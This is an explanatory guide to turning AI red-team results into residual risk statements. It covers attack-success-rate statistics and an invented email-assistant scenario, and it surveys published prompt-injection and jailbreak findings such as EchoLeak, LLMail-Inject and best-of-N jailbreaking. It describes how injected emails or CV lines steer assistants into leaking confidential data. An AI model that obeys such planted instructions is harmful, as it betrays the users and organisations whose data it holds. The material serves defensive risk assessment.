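# Turning AI red-team findings into residual risk statements

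## What a residual risk statement is and what red-team results leave out

An AI red team is a group of people or a set of programs that attacks an AI system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The team usually summarizes its results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts judged successful under the test conditions. Assessors write a residual risk statement for the person who must approve, limit or refuse a deployment. They describe what harm remains likely with the safeguards in place, how sure they are, and what would change their assessment.

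Suppose a red team reports that 3% of its attacks succeeded. The decision-maker still does not know how many attacks to expect. If each attempt by outsiders has the same 3% chance, 20 attempts a year would produce an average of 0.6 successes, and 5,000 would produce 150. The figure also leaves out the harm from a success, which would be far greater for a leaked merger plan than for a leaked lunch menu. And it covers only the attacks this team made. A more patient attacker, or one who has studied the system's defences, might succeed much more often.

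### What red teams look for

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term "red team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a Prussian army war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and follow it through Cold War simulations into computer security. They argue that red teaming was always meant to question a plan's assumptions early, and they object that AI companies now mostly look for flaws in models they have already built.

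*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the aims of Microsoft's red team, drawing on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. The team tries to imitate real attacks on a whole product, including the filters, databases and tools around the model, and to find harms for which nobody has yet written a test. It distinguishes this from safety benchmarking, which compares models by running the same prompts through each. An operation starts from an impact that would matter, such as stolen data, and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it.

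The Microsoft team describes a finding under five headings: the system, the actor it imitated, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. None of these is a frequency or a sum of money. A method for finding weaknesses doesn't need either, but someone has to supply both before a finding can inform a decision. Majumdar and his co-authors want organisations to rank findings by risk, fix them and check the fixes, and they call red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise".

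Two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections, come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse, and the attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts text into material that the system reads, and the system acts on it as an instruction. According to the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the weakness comes from joining untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without needing access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

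Whether such an attack "succeeded" depends on the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed used an ASR. They then ran eight automated judges over the same 520 responses from one model, Llama-3, and got ASRs ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%; a human annotator's count gave 5.0%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as a statistical estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a particular range of attacker goals, definition of success and set of test conditions. If the red team leaves any of these unstated, a reader cannot tell what the 3% estimates.

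### Risk, residual risk and acceptance

ISO 31073, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management vocabulary, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management*, 2022). A note adds that risk is usually expressed through its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. An ASR measures only one part of the likelihood, how often an attempt works once somebody makes one.

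Residual risk is the risk remaining after risk treatment, which is ISO's term for whatever an organisation does to modify a risk. The organisation might stop the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less harmful, or share the loss with an insurer. ISO also notes that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, which for AI systems matters at least as much as the definition itself. A list of unfixed findings is therefore not a statement of residual risk, because it omits the attacks that nobody found.

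The same vocabulary defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and the organisation must keep monitoring and reviewing the risks it has accepted. ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO, 2022), which gives guidance on information security, has a separate clause on accepting residual risks. A manager who signs on the basis of "3% of attacks succeeded" has not made an informed decision, because that figure doesn't identify the risk being accepted.

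### Why a finding is a frequency

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that security flaws in ordinary software are usually reproducible. The same input causes the same failure, so repeating the test shows whether the repair worked. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally choosing each at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the most likely tokens. Because of this randomness, an assistant that receives the same malicious email twice may follow its instructions only once.

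Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, does not fully remove this variation. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one prompt sent 1,000 times at temperature zero returned 80 different completions. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on other users' traffic, slightly changes the arithmetic. For identical prompts repeated at temperature zero, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small, older models.

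A model can word the same refusal in many ways, but whether an attack succeeds can also vary between attempts. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes a jailbreak prompt that worked in 5 attempts out of 10, from a method with a published ASR of 80%. This variation makes a retest less conclusive. If an attack works on 3% of tries, ten repeats will all fail about 74% of the time, and an engineer who has changed nothing could conclude that the fault is gone.

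An average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across messages. An ASR of 3% could come from 100 messages that each have a small chance of working, or from three that always work and 97 that never do. The second case is more urgent, because anyone who learns one of the three working messages can use it at will. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model many times at different temperatures. The average success rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the success probabilities of individual prompts changed a great deal.

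Like the target, the tester can vary between runs, at least when the tester is an AI. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI-driven penetration testing, mentions two customers who re-ran the same scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings.

### Why a test covers only what someone tried

Repeating attacks accounts for chance, but it doesn't cover attacks that are missing from the test. A form that expects a date accepts a narrow range of inputs. In SQL injection, an attacker uses a web form to send commands to a database, and engineers can prevent this by passing the data in a way that the database can never read as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent defense because they process both instructions and data as text to continue. He says a filter for known bad phrases fails because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack", and he expects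 prompt injection to remain a residual risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this view: for any output that a model has some chance of producing, a sufficiently long prompt exists that will elicit it.

A red team tests only what its members thought to try, which is not a random sample of what attackers will send. Sending the same 100 messages 10,000 times would measure the success rate of those 100 very precisely but would not show whether a different message would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low. It lists factors that can shift a red team's results, including who is on the team, what instructions they had, how many rounds of attack they ran and which tools the model could use.

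Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states that a measured rate of harm depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, how the testers drew their sample, and the threat model (who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can spend). Changing any of these except the model changes the rate, even though the model is the same. Kaur also notes that a harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the system is capable of it, while a clean result is almost no evidence about whether it is, however many trials the testers ran.

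### The parts of the statement

A residual risk statement needs seven parts. Red-team results feed most of them, but complete almost none.

| Part | What the assessors write down | What a red-team result contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Who does what to which system, and what harm follows | Evidence that the route exists, if an attack succeeded |
| Likelihood over a period | How often the harm will occur, or how probable it is, by a given date | The chance of success per attempt, for the attacks in the test |
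| Harm | How large the loss is and who bears it | The type of impact, seldom its size |
| Safeguards assumed | The filters, permissions and monitoring that must stay in place | The configuration under test |
| Confidence | How well the evidence supports the estimates, and where it is thin | The number of trials, and the skill and effort of the team |
| Owner | The person with the authority and accountability to accept the risk or order it reduced | Nothing |
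| Expiry | The date or change after which the statement lapses | The date of the test and the version tested |

The likelihood needs a time period because a rate per attempt doesn't show how often something will happen over time. Converting "3% of attempts" into "once in two years" requires a forecast of the number of attempts, which must be based on incident records, knowledge of the attackers or judgement alone. ISO's vocabulary allows for this because its definition of "likelihood" covers subjective estimates as well as measured ones, in words or in numbers. The assessors state in the confidence entry which kind they used.

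The safeguards belong in the statement because the estimate holds only while they are in place. If the red team ran its attacks with a mail filter on and an administrator later turns it off, the 3% no longer applies. A new model version can also make the estimate out of date, so the statement needs an expiry even when nothing has gone wrong.

Organisations already have methods for producing residual risk statements. In ISO risk management, an organisation repeatedly identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against criteria it set beforehand, and treats them. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) estimates losses by combining how many times a year a threat will cause a loss with how much each loss will cost. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

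### An invented example: the email assistant

A firm with 2,000 staff wants an AI assistant that can read incoming mail, search the firm's shared documents and send mail. The firm fears that a message from an outsider could make the assistant send confidential documents out of the firm. The firm and all figures about it are invented.

Each of the three abilities is ordinary on its own. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the danger comes from combining them, because text from an untrusted source can then steer a program that can both fetch confidential material and send it anywhere. Real products have had this flaw. The same study describes EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security discovered in 2025. One email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, retrieve company data and pass it to the sender. On 3 December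 2026 Cato AI Labs disclosed three more such routes under the name ReLeak. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, the victim did not have to open the message. Microsoft has fixed all of these flaws, and neither disclosure came with any known theft from a customer.

These cases show that the firm's scenario is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often to expect it. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but neither score estimates how often an attack will happen in a given period. Attempts of some kind do arrive in ordinary email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users. No test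 of the assistant can measure how many such emails will reach this firm in a year.

The risk owner, a senior manager who is accountable for the loss if it happens, makes the decision. That manager can approve the assistant for all 2,000 staff, approve it with limits (such as requiring a person to confirm any message to an outside address), or refuse it.

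## Defining the risk scenario before testing

The manager deciding about the email assistant is worried about confidential documents leaving the firm. A red team could attack the assistant for a month without ever testing for that. It might get the assistant to insult a colleague or reveal its setup instructions, count each of these as a success, and report a rate with no bearing on the decision. So the assessors and the risk owner settle six things before anyone runs an attack:

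- the asset, meaning what the firm could lose
- the attacker, including what that person knows and has access to
- the route by which the attack reaches the system
- the harmful outcome, described so that two people reading the logs would agree whether it happened
- the attacker's budget of attempts, time and money
- the unit of exposure, which is whatever the rate is "per": a message, a user, a year, or a campaign (all the messages one attacker sends in pursuit of one goal)

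Changing only the attack route and the number of attempts can greatly change a red-team result. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which it has since replaced. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards. A tester asked only whether Opus 4.6 "resists prompt injection" could truthfully report any of these results.

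Attack success also depends on the route in newer models. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) tested eight models acting as web agents, programs that browse and use websites for someone. The attacker had 100 attempts per website, learned after each one how far it had got, and could not see inside the model. Some attacks added text to the user's own instruction, while others planted content in a web page. Claude Sonnet 5.5 clicked on planted buttons or links at most 2.3% of the time across four kinds of planted content, but attacks added to the user's instruction succeeded 32.9% of the time. Its overall attack success rate was 15.2%. That overall figure includes a route unavailable to an outsider who emails the firm, because the outsider cannot edit what an employee types.

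### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain why these choices have to come first by separating three kinds of claim that people make from an ASR. Suppose a test gives one jailbreak an ASR of 65% and another 40%. The descriptive claim is that the judge marked a larger share of the first jailbreak's attacks as successes, which is true of that test. The inferential claim is that the first would also succeed more often on requests outside the test. The evaluative claim is that the first is the better jailbreak, or that a system is unsafe because of it.

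Red-team findings can be compared to the results of a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% on the old one do, those are facts about the people in the trial. Extending them to other patients requires a statistical inference. Calling the new treatment superior also requires a judgment that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. A red team usually provides a descriptive claim, but a residual risk statement is an evaluative one, so the assessors have to justify both the generalization and the choice of measure.

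Nobody can observe the probability behind an ASR directly. Chouldechova and colleagues write it in terms of the success criteria, *s*, which equal 1 when a response counts as undesirable; the goal distribution, *D*, which includes how often each goal comes up; and the test conditions, *C*, which include the attacker's resources and information. For a single attempt,

α = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1],

where *P* is a goal drawn from *D* and *R* is the system's response under *C*. The red team substitutes a finite list of prompts for *D* and a judge for *s*, and the ASR is the result. (Judges make mistakes, and the next section deals with correcting for them.)

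Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR measures the probability it is meant to measure. A probability that is measured precisely may still not be worth knowing. Chouldechova and her co-authors give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which a tester could measure very accurately without learning anything about safety.

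A risk owner with only one system still needs comparable rates. The manager at the email firm will want to compare the assistant's rates before and after a repair, with and without human confirmation, and against any limit the firm has set.

### Comparing unlike rates

The clearest failure of coherence that Chouldechova and colleagues describe comes from a 2023 experiment by Yangsibo Huang and other researchers on Llama 2 13B, an open model. A method called Generation Exploitation scored 0.89, while an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model selects words. For each request, it generated eight responses under each of 49 settings (392 in all), selected the most promising one, and counted a success if that response complied. Greedy Coordinate Gradient spent 500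 steps refining a string of text to add to the request, then generated a single response.

The difference in attempts could account for much of the gap between the two scores. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 0.89 estimates how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does, so the two aren't directly comparable. Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger method, but this experiment can't show whether it is. A fairer test would have given the other method 392 tries as well, using strings from different stages of its refinement.

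Chouldechova's team then tested how often simply repeating a request would work. They took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response complied for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported score of 88%, also counting the best of about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60% on this model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is little evidence that a published jailbreak helps if it doesn't clearly outperform repetition.

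Even "best of several" has more than one meaning. Some papers report the share of goals for which at least one attack works, and others report the success rate of the single best attack, sometimes under the same name. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the result is 100% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

The attacker's budget in the scenario determines which of these measures the red team should report. A one-attempt rate suits a criminal who sends the same email once to thousands of companies. The share of goals achieved within *k* attempts, written ASR@k, suits someone who keeps trying against one company.

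The same 160 requests lacked measurement validity because many of them were not harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories the models complied with between 80% and 94% of requests without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had also reported success rates above 80% for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova's team judged that answering the ten prompts in that category would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly allowed in two. The high rates reflected the choice of prompts at least as much as any weakness in the models.

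This framework is difficult to apply to security because it treats goals as random draws from a distribution, while attackers look for whatever works and then repeat it. An assessor can define *D* exactly and still have no evidence that it matches what real attackers do. The framework does make this assumption visible, so others can object to it. By its own account, the framework also doesn't apply to every kind of red teaming, since a team looking for one working example of a flaw doesn't need a distribution.

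### Averages over unequal harms

Assessors need a separate attack success rate (ASR) for each outcome that would matter differently to the risk owner. For example, two hypothetical assistants that each fail in 30 of 1,000 attacks both have an ASR of 3%, even if one adds advertisements to summaries and the other sends out confidential documents. A third assistant that adds 29 advertisements and leaks one merger plan has the same ASR. Its average loss per successful attack would greatly overstate the loss from an advertisement and greatly understate the loss from the leak.

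Published ASRs often average in this way. The 326 malicious goals in Huang and colleagues' test range from opening a page to completing a transaction. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of web agents under social engineering attacks, reports separate average success rates of 80.9% for abuse of permissions and 56.4% for disclosure of sensitive data. The combined figure would mislead a firm worried about disclosure. The firm also shouldn't conclude that its agent protects data better than permissions, because the testers may have written disclosure attacks that were harder to carry out. Chouldechova's team warn about this problem, comparing it to setting a novice exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Rates for different harms are comparable when the attempts come from real use of the system.

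In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Averaging the levels would therefore hide serious findings. For example, one critical finding and nine informational ones average 0.4, which is below "low". The scale has four components, which are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. The first two describe what the attacker gains, while the last two affect likelihood. An assessor who used the level as a measure of harm and then multiplied it by a likelihood would therefore count part of the likelihood twice.

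### From the model's lapse to the completed harm

The model has failed when the email assistant follows a stranger's instruction, but the firm suffers a loss only when a document leaves the firm. If a red team records only one of these events, assessors have to guess about the other.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant by sending it emails. The assistant had several defences. To win, an email had to reach the model, escape detection, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level for retrieving information, the message had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. The first phase drew 370,724 submissions. The table combines the organisers' counts with an analysis of the same data in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents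 Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026).

| What counts as a success | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| The assistant uses its email tool, whether or not a defence flags the attack | 11.1% |
| It uses the tool and no defence flags the attack | 1.9% |
| The message also goes to the right address | 1.6% |
| The message also has the right content | 0.8% |

Any of these could appear in a report as "the attack success rate". Hashmi and colleagues object to single yes-or-no labels because such labels don't show which step stopped an attack, and so where a defence would help. The last row also depends on the contest's rules, under which a message with the wrong content counted as a failure. But if an assistant sent out a different confidential document from the one the attacker wanted, the firm would still have a leak.

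The steps are also not independent. Detectors left about half of all submissions unflagged, and the assistant used its tool in 11.1% of cases. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 5.4% of submissions would evade detection and trigger the tool, but the actual figure was 1.9%. Emails blunt enough to make the assistant act were also easier to detect. The assistant used its tool for about 19% of the flagged emails that reached it and 4% of the unflagged ones. An assessor who combines steps has to measure each one among the attacks that got through the previous step.

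Changing the unit from submissions to teams matters even more than changing the criterion. Abdelnabi and colleagues distrust the success rate per submission because it "conflates difficulty with development effort": a team might send hundreds of failed submissions before one succeeds. They prefer the share of teams that eventually succeeded. For the profit-forecast task against GPT-4o-mini, an older model, that share was 60% with a text classifier as the defence and 17% with all the defences together. Fewer than 1% of submissions across the first phase succeeded. Someone who expects determined attackers needs the success rate per attacker, though contestants with months to spend and no penalty for failing may be more persistent than most criminals.

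Lapses are still worth recording because they are more common than completed harms and so reveal a change in the system sooner. A harmless lapse may also become harmful if an administrator later gives the assistant a new permission. In Huang and colleagues' test, agents clicked on malicious pop-ups 52.4% of the time, while the attacker's goal was achieved in 17.1% of pop-up attacks. The researchers measured attack success by checking the final state of the website rather than relying on the agent's account of its actions. But they counted an attack as successful only if the malicious change was still in place at the end. That rule suits an altered account setting, but not a leaked document, because a leak can't be undone.

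### Attack paths and the trouble with scoring them

An attack tree connects lapses to harms. The attacker's goal is at the root, the ways of reaching it are on the branches, and an attack path is one complete route through the tree. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) drew attack trees for a healthcare assistant with access to patient records. Each path runs from preconditions, such as a stolen login, through an execution step, such as a prompt injection, to an impact. They assign the impact only once, at the root, so an injection has no fixed severity. The same injection can lead to leaked records in one tree and to altered medical advice in another.

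The paper scores the paths with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the ten-point industry scale behind the two EchoLeak ratings. Its assistant exists only as a design and has no known flaws to score, so the paper matches each step to a similar published vulnerability and uses that vulnerability's "exploitability" score. This score combines how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. If any one of several steps would be enough, the paper takes the highest score, and if the attacker needs all of them, it takes the lowest. The preconditions for prompt injection score between 2.07 and 3.89, and any one of them is enough, so the paper uses 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for impact gives 7.5 after rounding, which CVSS rates as "high".

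Thirteen of the 15 branches that Nagaraja and Bahsi score come out at 7.5, because nearly all the attacks start from the internet and need no privileges, and each goal has one kind of high impact. They acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to compare defences and the tree itself to see how the risks differ. That is reasonable for engineers deciding what to build. The score is much less useful to a risk owner because, like the EchoLeak ratings, it gives no frequency, and it was calculated without attacking a system.

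A more serious problem is that taking the lowest score along a path misses the combined effect of successive defences. In their example, strengthening all the preconditions lowers the prompt injection path from 7.5 to 5.3. Adding human approval for high-impact actions, which falls in their most expensive category, leaves it at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi see an advantage in this because it discourages paying for two defences where one would do. But if 10% of attackers get past the first obstacle and 10% of those get past the second, only 1% reach the goal. The second obstacle cuts successful attacks tenfold, and the score doesn't reflect it. Human approval is one of the email firm manager's three options, so the manager needs a method that can account for its effect.

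The tree is worth keeping without the scores. For each step, the red team can measure what share of the attacks that completed the previous step also completed it, then multiply those shares along the path.

### The email assistant's scenario

For the invented firm, the assessors write:

> Within twelve months of the assistant's release to all 2,000 staff, an outsider who has no account at the firm and knows only public facts about the assistant sends staff up to 20 emails in one campaign, causing the assistant to send at least one document marked confidential to an address outside the firm.

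The limit of 20 emails, like the other figures, is invented. A real firm might choose a different limit, but it would have to choose before the test. The red team measures success per campaign, and the number of campaigns in a year is a separate forecast. The wording "marked confidential" lets anyone check the outcome against the outgoing mail log, but it misses sensitive documents that nobody marked. Dishonest employees and stolen accounts need separate scenarios.

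The path has five steps: an email gets through the mail filter, and the assistant reads it during some task, follows the instruction in it, opens a confidential document, and sends the document out. The red team logs all five steps. It runs the test once with the assistant free to send mail and once with a person confirming each outside message. Everything else stays the same so that the manager can compare the two rates.

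If the assessors had instead written "The assistant may be vulnerable to prompt injection", testers could have got whichever result they wanted, alarming or reassuring, while still testing what the sentence describes. They could have typed attacks straight into the assistant as if they were employees and counted every time it added a silly phrase to a summary, or they could have sent a few well-known attack phrases once each and reported that none worked.

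The statement "Outsiders will rarely get confidential documents out through the assistant" names the harm, but it doesn't specify how many emails an attacker can send or whether to measure success per email or per campaign. If 3% of emails succeed, a tester can report that 97% fail and call success rare. But if each email has an independent 3% chance of success, about 46% of 20-email campaigns will succeed at least once. Unless the choice between these two rates is put in writing before testing, the tester can make it after seeing the results.

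## Estimating success rates from repeated trials

The invented firm's red team now tests the email assistant, leaving it free to send mail. The team writes 40 test scenarios, each with its own attack email, confidential document and employee task, such as summarizing the morning's mail. It runs each scenario 25 times, resets the assistant before every try, and never rewrites an email in response to a result. In 30 of the 1,000 attempts a confidential document leaves the firm. All 30 come from six scenarios, which succeed 14, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 times. The other 34 never succeed. (These figures are invented, like the firm.)

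The attack success rate is 3.0% per attempt. Repeating the same test would probably give a slightly different rate, and testing a new set of 40 scenarios might give a very different one. The assessors need to know how much the rate could vary in each case before they write a likelihood into the statement.

### Intervals around a rate

If every attempt were an independent trial with the same chance of success, the number of successes would follow the binomial distribution. The observed rate p̂ would have a standard error of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which for 30 successes in 1,000 is 0.54 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 3% gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 4.1%. The "95%" means that if the team repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

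This simple interval works badly when successes are rare. With no successes at all, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the firm it gives 2.1% to 4.3%.

When a test has no successes, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the true success rate. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 1,000 attempts with no successes, that is about 0.3%.

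Twenty-five clean attempts establish much less. The rule gives 12% and the exact calculation 11%, and this bound applies to each of the 34 scenarios that never succeeded. A scenario with an 11% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in about 90% of 20-email campaigns, so the team can't call any particular one of the 34 safe. (It is very unlikely that all 34 are that weak, because between them they failed 850 times.)

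### Why repeats of one scenario are not independent

The interval of 2.1% to 4.3% depends on the 1,000 attempts being independent, but the 25 tries of each scenario share an email, a document and a task. If a scenario has succeeded in 14 of 25 tries, we would expect the next try to succeed about half the time, not 3% of the time. More tries of that scenario improve its estimate but provide almost no information about the others.

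The remedy is to make the scenario the unit of analysis. The success rates for the 40 scenarios are 56%, 32%, 16%, 8%, 4%, 4% and 34 zeros. Their mean is still 3.0%, but their standard deviation is 10.3 points, so the standard error of the mean is 10.3/√40, or 1.6 points. The interval is about 0% to 6.2%, nearly three times as wide as before. The "design effect" is about 9, so the 1,000 attempts give roughly as much information about the average rate as 110 independent ones would.

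The lower end of 0% is an artefact, since documents did leave the firm, and a symmetrical interval suits such lopsided data poorly. A common alternative is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, calculates the mean, does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each scenario's attempts have to stay together in the draw, because resampling single attempts would make the interval too narrow again. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, resampled this way, treating each harmful behavior and its eight attacks as one unit.

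When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate depends on whether the assessor counts attempts or scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Applied to the 1,290 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. Applied to the 129 scenarios, it gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of such scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts. An assessor who wants to generalize to new scenarios should use the 2.3% bound, which still assumes that the new scenarios resemble the tested ones.

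### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in judging which attempts succeeded. Wan and colleagues compared eight judges on the same responses and found that their success rates differed by a factor of four. The firm's own test uses the outgoing mail log as the judge, so mistakes should be rare. Many red teams instead use an AI model to judge each response.

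If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the analyst can correct the rate. Let *t* be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. When the true rate is *p*, the judge will report

*J* = *t*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*), and so *p* = (*J* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

Suppose a judge marks 46 of 1,000 attempts as successes, *t* is 90%, and *f* is 2%. The corrected rate is (0.046 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 3.0%. About 19 of the 46 marks are false alarms.

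The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *f*. If the 2% comes from four judge mistakes in 200 failures that people checked, its Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The low end would make the corrected rate 4.3%, and the high end would make it negative. When successes are rare, having people check every attempt the judge marks as a success, plus a random sample of the rest to find missed successes, is usually better. Here that means reading 46 transcripts and the sample, which is far less work than estimating *f* precisely.

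False alarms distort the results more when the team counts scenarios in which an attack succeeds at least once. A judge with a 2% false alarm rate would record at least one success in 40% of perfectly secure scenarios after 25 tries each, and in 98% after 200.

Developers sometimes accept false alarms as the safer kind of mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an AI grader for browser attacks that misses almost no real successes but may count some failures as successes, and so calls the result a conservative estimate of robustness. That is reasonable for assessing one model but can mislead when comparing models. If *f* is 2% and *t* is 100%, reported rates of 3.0% and 2.5% correspond to true rates of about 1.0% and 0.5%, so a twofold difference looks small.

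### Success within several attempts

Six of the firm's 40 scenarios succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so its ASR@25 is 15%, with a Wilson interval of 7% to 29%. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, ASR@25 would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%.

The gap comes from the differences between scenarios. Two scenarios produced 22 of the 30 successes, but only the first success in each counts towards ASR@25, so 20 of those 22 did not raise it. Most of the attempts went to scenarios where success was rare or impossible. In general, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ rises steeply and then flattens as *p* grows, so averaging it over scenarios with different values of *p* always gives less than its value at the average *p*.

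The attacker in the firm's risk scenario sends up to 20 emails, not 25. For a scenario with *c* successes in *n* tries, the chance that *k* of those tries, chosen at random, include a success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With *k* = 20, that chance is 80% for each scenario with one success, 97% for the one with two, and nearly 100% for the three with more. Averaged over all 40 scenarios, ASR@20 is 14%.

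This 14% applies to an attacker who picks one scenario and repeats it. If the attacker instead chose a scenario at random for each of the 20 emails, each email would have an average success chance of 3%, so the earlier figure for independent emails would apply and 46% of campaigns would succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives separate formulas for these two kinds of attacker. Having few weak scenarios protects the firm against an attacker who repeats one scenario, but much less against one who varies them. The assessors should report both figures, because the test doesn't show which kind of attacker the firm will face.

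Real tests show the same gap. The table uses Anthropic's figures for models with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. The last column shows the result expected if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | Predicted from equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
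| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 98% |

The coding and computer-use success rates per attempt are almost identical, but attacks succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the computer-use scenarios. That one scenario must have accounted for about 15 successes in 200 attempts. Reporting only "about 0.5%" would hide this difference, which affects both the risk and the repair, since one vulnerable scenario is easier to investigate than 13. However, the interval for 1 of 14 runs from 1% to 31%, so the computer-use result is much less certain than a reader might expect from 2,800 attempts.

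### Predicting success beyond the test budget

An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than a red team can. Measuring ASR@1,000 directly for the firm would take 40,000 runs. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main method for predicting it instead. In the attack it describes, the attacker makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends new versions until one works. The success rate rose sharply with the number of versions, *N*, along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. Feng and colleagues later derived a very similar curve from a statistical model and named their method SABER.

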